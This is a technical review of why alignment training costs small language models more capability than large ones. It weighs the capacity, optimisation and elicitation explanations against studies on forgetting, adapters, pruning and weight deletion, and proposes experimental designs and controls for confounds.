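In *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, published in October 2026, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) explain how a model can lose access to many facts at once. They use a simple network that looks up each fact with a key, which is a vector that represents the question. All keys share a common part of strength α, because questions such as "Where does this person live?" resemble each other. If h is the network's internal vector for an old fact, training on new facts moves it at approximately the rate

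$$\dot h = -\alpha\,\bar\delta$$

where δ̄ is the average gradient of the loss over the new facts. This average is the same for every old fact, so all the old vectors move together in the same direction.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives the correct old answer "Boston" a score of 5, another old answer 3, and a new answer 2. If the common shift adds 4 to the score of every new answer, the new answer ranks first with 6. But Boston still scores higher than the other old answer, and subtracting 4 from the new answers' scores makes Boston the top answer again.

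In these experiments, recall of old facts collapsed, partly recovered while the model trained only on new facts, and then slowly declined. Palit and colleagues trace the recovery to normalisation, which keeps each internal vector at a fixed length. Because the length is fixed, a large shift common to the vectors leaves little room for the information that distinguishes one fact from another. This doesn't harm the new facts at first, but once the model has learned them individually, the shift interferes with them too, and training reverses it. Separate changes to each old fact keep accumulating and cause the slow decline, which is real forgetting.

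Researchers tested the idea by fine-tuning OLMo 2 1B on two kinds of new facts. Recall of old facts collapsed and then recovered when the new facts were about invented people with randomly chosen employers and cities, but it never recovered when they were about real products and their manufacturers. A product's type hints at its manufacturer, so the common shift remained useful and training did not undo it.

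Removing the single strongest direction from each weight update restored most of the old facts in both cases, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. The edit also lowered recall of the new facts. But once the model had partly learned the new facts, the edited version recalled more old facts than the unedited model had at the same new-fact accuracy, so at least part of the loss was avoidable.

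Palit and colleagues did not study preference training, but their explanation suggests how it might cause a lasting tax. Preferred answers share features such as a polite tone and a cautious opening. Shifting all answers towards these features would keep improving the training objective, so training might never reverse the shift. The resulting tax could last indefinitely even if the model still had most of the knowledge it seemed to have lost.

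### Fast suppression and slow decay

*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (November 2026) reports an artificial-grammar experiment in which models stopped using the rules missing from their fine-tuning text long before their internal representations of those rules decayed. It attributes the two stages to different kinds of change in the weights.

Adam, a common optimiser, moves each weight by roughly the learning rate η per step. If the steps all point the same way, the weight travels a distance d in about d/η steps. If their directions are random, they mostly cancel, and the same distance takes about (d/η)² steps. For a distance of 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.0001, that is 100 steps compared with 10,000. Halving the learning rate raises these to 200 and 40,000.

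The measurements matched both formulas, with the time before the model stopped using the missing rules scaling as 1/η and the time before its representations decayed scaling as 1/η². The behaviour therefore changes through a consistent push from the training data, while the representations decay through accumulated noise. A higher learning rate shortens both times and the gap between them, so it is more likely to erase knowledge that the model had only stopped using.

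Displacement does not explain the slow decay, because the fine-tuning text contained no new rules to replace the old ones. A penalty that pulled the weights towards their pretrained values also delayed or prevented the decay while leaving the change in behaviour intact, so the network had room for both the old rules and the new behaviour.

The same order appeared in a small model that learned English and French and then trained on English alone. It stopped writing good French before step 100, but its representations of French deteriorated only after that point. The model recovered French at once if French text returned to its training early enough, but relearned it much less readily if the text returned later. Tests on two Qwen coding models, with 0.5B and 1.5B parameters, showed output declining before representations only in some cases. It is unclear whether larger models keep hidden knowledge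 for longer.

### How to tell hidden skills from lost ones

Researchers have several ways to look for a skill that a model no longer shows, and each detects something different.

A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's internal vectors to predict something, such as which grammar rule produced a phrase. If it succeeds, the vectors contain that information. But the model may be unable to use the information in its answers, and a powerful probe can learn the task by itself. A probe may also fail only because it was applied to the wrong layer or designed to detect the wrong kind of pattern.

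Few-shot prompts test whether the whole model can still use the skill. They change no weights, so a model that recovers with a few examples has not lost the ability. A failure to recover is harder to interpret, particularly in a small model. Askell and colleagues found that small models handled a long prompt poorly, so examples might fail to bring out a skill that a small model still has. Few-shot tests could then overstate how much small models lost and wrongly favour the capacity explanation.

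Brief retraining can recover a skill that no prompt brings out, but it may instead teach the skill again. Zheng and colleagues avoided this problem by using random facts about people and testing the model on people who were not in the retraining data. This would not work for arithmetic, because a model can learn a general method from half of the problems and apply it to the rest. For such skills, researchers would need to give the same retraining to a similar model that never had the skill, and see whether the model being studied learns faster.

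Recovering an old skill by retraining also does not rule out displacement if the model loses its aligned behaviour in the process. A saturated network might have room for only one of the two at a time and switch between them with a little training. To show that the model has room for both, retraining must restore the old skill while preserving the aligned behaviour.

### What fits capacity and what fits elicitation

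The table compares the main results with each explanation. Capacity here means displacement from a network that has run out of room.

| Result | Capacity | Elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| Large models gained zero-shot but not few-shot (Bai and colleagues) | Fits the lack of loss, but not the gain | Fits the gain, but not the lack of loss |
| A prompt made only small models worse at code (Askell and colleagues) | Does not fit | Fits, if the prompt suppresses skill in small models |
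| The smallest models gained most (Wang and colleagues) | Does not fit | Fits only if large base models already show most of their skill |
| Larger models forgot less and gained less (*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*) | Fits the smaller loss | Does not fit |
| Old facts returned after a small edit to the weights (Palit and colleagues) | Does not fit for those facts | Fits, since the model still held them |

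There is good evidence that elicitation explains the alignment bonus. Spare capacity alone would not produce a bonus, and on code a prompt produced a slightly larger one than RLHF did. There is much weaker evidence that every model loses the same amount and that the loss is merely hidden in large ones. If that were true, few-shot scores would fall in large models after alignment training, but Bai and colleagues' average scores did not.

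Larger models may show a smaller tax both because they lose less skill in alignment training and because the training brings out more of their hidden skill. In a made-up example, a small model loses 4 points and gains 1 from elicitation, while a large one loses 1 and gains 3. The small model's score falls by 3 points and the large model's rises by 2. Of that 5-point difference, 3 points come from the smaller loss and 2 from elicitation. Spare capacity may not explain the 3 points, since gentler optimisation or a smaller change to the large model's weights could also produce them.

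## Experiments that could confirm or refute the capacity explanation

Comparing models of different sizes is not enough to show why small models lose more skill in alignment training. A larger model has more capacity, but it may also train differently and have more hidden skill. Researchers can separate these causes by changing one condition at a time.

The table gives each explanation's prediction for seven such changes. "Loss" means skill lost at a fixed level of alignment. The elicitation column assumes that alignment training removes the same amount of skill at every size.

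| Change | Capacity | Optimisation | Elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| More parameters at equal tokens per parameter | Loss falls and stops above some size | Loss stays level if the settings suit every size | Zero-shot tax changes, but few-shot loss stays level |
| More pretraining at fixed size | Loss grows, and no repair removes it | Loss grows, but gentler training removes it | Zero-shot gain changes, but few-shot loss stays level |
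| Added replay | A full network keeps old skills only by learning less | Most of the loss disappears | Any benefit is similar at every size |
| Lower learning rate | Loss remains at the target | Loss falls | Any benefit is similar at every size |
| Few-shot in place of zero-shot testing | Small models still lose more | Small models still lose more | The difference between sizes disappears |
| Pruning before alignment | Loss grows | Loss stays level after recovery and retuning | Few-shot loss stays level |
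| Parameters added before alignment | Loss falls, even compared with a matched control | The control does equally well | Few-shot loss stays level |

No single row separates all three explanations. The capacity and optimisation explanations both predict greater loss after longer pretraining and that small models will lose more in few-shot tests. Replay and lower learning rates help separate them. Marek and colleagues ran several of these tests with Spanish or maths as the new task, but not with preferences.

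### A design that tests all three explanations

A stronger experiment would combine the changes in one model family:

1. Pretrain at least five sizes, for example from 100M to 10B parameters, on the same mixture of text at 20 tokens per parameter. Pretraining should then fill a similar fraction of each network. Let the learning rate decay fully in every run.
2. Set one alignment target, such as harmful answers to at most 5% of unseen requests. Also limit refusals of harmless requests, or a model could meet the target by refusing everything. Collect preferences on answers from all the sizes, so that the feedback does not suit only the largest.
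3. Tune the learning rate at each size, with the same number of trials. If the best rate is at the edge of the range, extend the range. Compare the models when they reach the target, not after a fixed number of steps.
4. Test capability before and after alignment, both zero-shot and few-shot. Also measure prediction loss on pretraining text, because small models may handle few-shot prompts badly.
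5. Repeat the training with several amounts of replay. At each size, the smallest loss among the runs that reach the target is an upper estimate of the unavoidable loss.
6. Repeat the experiment with random facts added to the alignment data, in amounts large enough to fill the smaller networks. This checks that the design can detect displacement when there is too much to store.

The random facts also allow a numerical test. Under the capacity explanation, the model size below which storing them displaces old skills should be proportional to the number of bits stored. If 10 million bits displace old skills only in models below 200M parameters, 20 million bits should displace them only below 400M. Young's theory instead predicts that the tax declines smoothly with width, and the same runs could produce the plot of per-task tax against width that Young proposed.

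Suppose, with invented numbers, that ordinary alignment training lowers a small model's zero-shot score by 3 points and leaves a large model's unchanged. If even one training run brought the small model to the alignment target without reducing its capabilities, lack of capacity could not be the cause of the drop, provided that the tests were precise and broad enough to detect a loss.

The optimisation explanation would be doubtful if the small model still lost about 3 points under the best recipe while the large one lost nothing. An untested recipe might still prevent the loss, so researchers should also train the small model on pretraining text and alignment data together from the start. If the small model still lost points, lack of capacity would be much more plausible.

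Elicitation could explain the pattern if both models lost 3 points few-shot and the large one made up its loss in zero-shot tests, but not if the few-shot loss shrank with size as much as the zero-shot tax did. A mixed result is quite possible. For example, if the best recipe cut the small model's few-shot loss from 3 points to 1, at least 2 points were avoidable and at most 1 was due to capacity.

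### Adding parameters before training

Adila, Mazzawi and colleagues (2026), in *Grow, Don't Overwrite*, enlarged a trained model without changing its outputs. A feed-forward layer multiplies its input X by a matrix W₁, sets negative values to zero (ReLU) and multiplies the result by a second matrix, W₂. The researchers duplicated W₁ and gave each copy half of W₂:

$$\text{ReLU}(XW_1)\,\tfrac12 W_2 + \text{ReLU}(XW_1)\,\tfrac12 W_2 = \text{ReLU}(XW_1)\,W_2$$

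Adila and colleagues then froze the original weights of Gemma3-1B and trained only the copies, which add about 60% to its parameter count. On translation and on judging whether one sentence follows from another, the enlarged model learned about as well as the original did under ordinary fine-tuning. It kept almost all of its score on WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, whereas ordinary fine-tuning on the same two tasks reduced that score to almost zero. They found the same pattern in a 4B model.

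The collapse probably overstates the loss of skill, so it supports the capacity explanation less strongly than it appears to. WinoGrande questions have two options, so guessing would score about 50%. A score near zero suggests the model had stopped giving answers in the expected form. The learning rate was also 0.001, more than ten times the highest rate Shenfeld and colleagues used for supervised fine-tuning. A lower rate might have prevented much of the damage without any new parameters.

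Enlarging the model also changed the optimisation. Half of each original feed-forward layer's output could not change, because it came from frozen weights. If training changes the copy of W₁ by Δ and leaves W₂ alone, the layer's output changes by

$$\tfrac12\big[\text{ReLU}(X(W_1+\Delta))-\text{ReLU}(XW_1)\big]W_2$$

This is exactly half the effect the same change would have had in the original network. The model could therefore forget less because its behaviour changes less.

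Freezing can reduce forgetting without adding parameters. In *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026), average forgetting fell sharply once the researchers froze more than about 95% of a network. Part of the reason may be that a network learns less when most of it is frozen. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) reports that freezing different parts of a model reduced forgetting only to the extent that it reduced the learning of new facts. A fair comparison must therefore match how much the models learn.

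Adding parameters does not always prevent forgetting. When Adila and colleagues froze a model's original weights and added layers that started at zero, forgetting got worse with each added layer. The new layers increased the model's capacity, but they could still disrupt the output of the old ones.

A network of the original size would be a better control. Researchers could train half of the units in each feed-forward layer and freeze everything else. They could then enlarge a second network using Adila and colleagues' method and train the same number of copied units. After tuning the learning rate for both, they would compare the networks at the same score on the new task and the same divergence from the starting model. If the enlarged network still forgot less, its extra capacity would be a good explanation.

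Experiments on networks that are wider from the start need a different control. *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically* examined several possible reasons why width helps, including gradients that are closer to perpendicular and features that change less. Graldi and colleagues directly controlled how much features change with a setting, γ₀. In their image networks, the value that best balanced learning and forgetting was about 0.1 at every width. If this carries over to language models, researchers could tune the setting in a small model and keep it fixed as they add width.

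### Small adapters and separate experts

An earlier experiment also combined new parameters with frozen ones. Dou, Zhou and colleagues (2023) found in *LoRAMoE* that tuning Llama-2-7B on millions of instruction examples damaged the model's recall of facts. On TriviaQA questions that did not overlap with the training data, accuracy fell from 33.5% to 21.6%.

Dou and colleagues trained the damaged model further on factual questions, but it reached only 13.7%, compared with 36.2% for a model trained on those questions alone. This suggests that the facts were gone, or at least very hard to recover, and that the model was not just failing to show what it knew.

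They then froze the original model and added six small adapters to each feed-forward layer, with a router to set how much each one contributed. This version scored 38.5%. Judging by their dimensions, the adapters increased the parameter count by at most about 0.5%, so extra storage probably doesn't explain the whole benefit. A single adapter on a frozen model scored 33.4%, almost the same as the original model, which suggests that much of the benefit came from freezing. The training data also included factual questions, which may explain some of the improvement.

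*Multi-Head Attention as a Source of Catastrophic Forgetting in MoE Transformers* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about interference. A mixture-of-experts model usually chooses experts for each token based on one vector that combines many kinds of information. Chen and colleagues split this vector into slices and chose experts for each slice separately. They trained Qwen3 models on eight tasks in sequence and measured how many percentage points their scores on earlier tasks changed.

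| Model | Ordinary routing | Separate routing for each slice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | −11.2 | −4.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | −5.5 | −5.1 |

The small model forgot about twice as much as the large one with ordinary routing, but slightly less than the large one with separate routing. Final performance improved at both sizes, so the small model did not forget less simply because it learned less.

Chen and colleagues also found that forgetting was greater where one expert handled more varied combinations of features. If the two designs have similar numbers of parameters, this is good evidence that interference caused most of the difference between sizes. Each slice has its own experts, so a clean test must hold the total number of parameters fixed.

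### Removing parameters

Pruning sets some of a network's weights to zero, which should reduce its capacity. If the capacity explanation is right, pruning a model before alignment should increase its alignment tax. Pruning also damages the model, which complicates the test. In *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (2023), removing half the weights lowered LLaMA-7B's average score on seven tests from 60.0 to 54.2. Fine-tuning raised it to 58.2.

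Alignment training might also repair some of the damage from pruning, and that gain would hide an alignment tax. Researchers should therefore retrain the pruned model on ordinary text until it stops improving, then measure its baseline score before aligning it.

Pruning might also reduce interference. Guha and Lakshman (2024), in *On the Diminishing Returns of Width for Continual Learning*, predict less error in sequential learning when each row of a weight matrix contains more zeros. This benefit could offset the harm from lower capacity, so an unchanged tax after pruning would be weak evidence against the capacity explanation. A larger tax would support the capacity explanation only if the pruned model was no more sensitive to random noise in its weights than the unpruned one.

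Quantisation could also reduce a network's storage capacity while leaving every connection in place. The rounding would have to be much coarser than 8 bits per weight, because rounding to 8 bits hardly affected Allen-Zhu and Li's networks.

A model can even learn a new task when training can only delete weights. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Deleting Weights in LLM Post-Training*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to choose which weights to set to zero, and deleted fewer than 0.05% of the weights in each model. The table shows percentage accuracy on school maths problems.

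| Llama model | Before training | Training all weights | Deleting weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 1.2 | 60.5 | 54.4 |
| 3B | 53.5 | 82.5 | 81.5 |
| 8B | 60.3 | 83.2 | 83.6 |

When the researchers taught the models a maths task only by deleting weights, average accuracy on six older tests stayed within one point of its starting value at all three sizes. Ordinary training, which adjusts all the weights, lowered it by 1.3 to 3.1 points. The 8B model learned the task equally well either way, so at least part of its loss under ordinary training was avoidable. The 1B model learned less by deletion, so its better retention is weaker evidence that its loss was avoidable.

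Deletion may cause less forgetting because it changes the models' answers less. It kept the KL divergence from the starting model at or below 0.05, while training all the weights raised it to 1.0 in the 1B model and 1.5 in the 8B model. Changing fewer weights does not explain the result, because Lu and colleagues also trained new values for a random 0.05% of the weights, and those models forgot more.

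### Measuring capability cost at a fixed safety level

Canale, who defines the tax at a fixed safety target, suggests expressing the lost capability as training compute. For example, if an aligned model scores as well as a base model trained with 10% less compute, the tax is 10%. This makes models of different sizes easier to compare, because regaining two points on a test may take much more compute at one size than at another.

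Canale's pilot on Qwen2.5 measured only the effort needed to reach a target, not this capability cost. Canale published the analysis plan before seeing the results. The pilot trained small adapters on seven base models and counted the examples each model needed to reach a target and still meet it at the next checkpoint. One target was at most 10% false answers, and another was at most 5% risky answers to questions about power-seeking and similar dispositions.

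Capability entered the pilot only as a limit. A checkpoint did not count if accuracy on MMLU had fallen by more than two points.

Only the 0.5B model lost capability during training, and it met both targets in one of its six runs. In a replication on Qwen3 models from 0.6B to 14B, the smallest model never met either target.

The result looks like a capacity limit, but a lack of storage is an implausible cause, because a few thousand answers to two-choice questions carry at most a few thousand bits. Canale used a learning rate of 0.0001 at every size, which may have been wrong for the smallest model.

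Several additions would turn the pilot into a test of the capacity explanation:

- **Capability at the target.** Each run should continue until it meets the target, however much capability the model loses, and then measure the loss on a broad set of tests. Canale's MMLU check used 500 questions. If chance flipped 8% of them in each direction, the standard error of the change would be about 1.8 points, almost as large as the two-point limit.
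- **Repairs at each size.** A tuned learning rate and replay would show how much of the smallest model's loss was avoidable.
- **Few-shot tests.** These would help to separate lost skill from skill that the model no longer shows.
- **Equal pretraining per parameter.** If every Qwen2.5 model saw the same amount of text, the smallest had 144 times as many tokens per parameter as the largest.
- **Training without extra parameters.** The adapters added up to 2% to the smallest model but only 0.3% to the largest. Training the existing weights would remove this difference.

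The choice of target also affects the result. Before training, the rate of false answers was 53% in the smallest model and 12% in the largest, so the largest was already close to the 10% target. When Canale set the target at half of each model's starting rate instead, the exponent for the compute needed rose from 0.09 to 0.57, so much of the large models' apparent advantage came from starting closer to the fixed target. An experiment on the alignment tax should report results for both fixed and relative targets.

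### Confounds in comparisons across sizes

Using the same recipe at every size may suit some sizes better than others, but changing the recipe with size can also cause problems. In a separate study of classifiers, Canale found that the compute needed to resist a type of attack grew as N^0.60, but the smallest classifier had trained for 60 rounds and the largest for 5. Among the four smallest sizes, which all had the same number of rounds, the exponent was 0.25, with a 95% interval from −0.37 to 0.87. The best solution is to use the same tuning procedure at every size and let it choose the settings for each.

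Models may also learn the new task to different degrees. *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks* (2023) reports that greater width reduced forgetting only when the networks had not been trained to high accuracy on each task. A large model could therefore appear to resist forgetting because its training stopped too early.

Test scores have floors and ceilings that limit how large a tax or bonus they can show. A small model that scores 27% on four-option questions can lose only two points before it reaches the 25% expected from guessing, while a large model that scores 98% has little room to improve. The floor could explain why larger models appear to forget more, a trend that *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* attributes to Luo and others.

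Graldi and colleagues measured forgetting as a share of each network's original accuracy, but guessing can distort this measure as well. Suppose a large model falls from 60% to 50% on four-option questions and a small one falls from 30% to 27%. The large model loses 17% of its original accuracy and the small one 10%. If we first subtract the 25% expected from guessing, the large model loses 29% of its above-chance accuracy and the small one 60%, so the small model now shows the greater loss.

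Many studies compare only two or three sizes, which is rarely enough to estimate a trend. Canale gives a formula for the 95% margin of error, w, in a fitted exponent:

$$w = \frac{t_{m-2}\,\sigma}{\sqrt{S_{xx}}}, \qquad S_{xx} = \frac{(R\ln 10)^2\,m(m+1)}{12(m-1)}$$

Here m is the number of sizes, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale over R powers of ten. σ is the scatter of the logarithm of the measurements around the trend, and t is a multiplier that increases sharply as the number of sizes falls. Over two powers of ten, the margin is 0.87σ with five sizes and 3.9σ with three. A margin of 0.1 therefore requires scatter of about 11% with five sizes and less than 3% with three.

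Repeated runs at each size are also important. In Canale's pilot, the number of examples needed to reduce sycophancy seemed to rise sharply at 72B, but that result came from a single run, which needed more than 2,000. Two more runs reached the target with 128 to 256 examples.

The hardest confound to handle is how far each model moves from its base version. Training models for the same number of steps does not move them equally far. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, the 8B model moved further than the 1B model when all the weights were trained. Matching the distance does not fully solve the problem, because a small model may need to move further to reach the same level of alignment.

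Researchers should therefore compare forgetting both at equal alignment and at equal distance. If small models forget more only at equal alignment, their extra movement probably explains the difference. Limited capacity could still be the reason they have to move further. Researchers could test this by adding parameters to the small model and checking whether it then reaches the target alignment with less movement. The control described above would rule out the effect of freezing.
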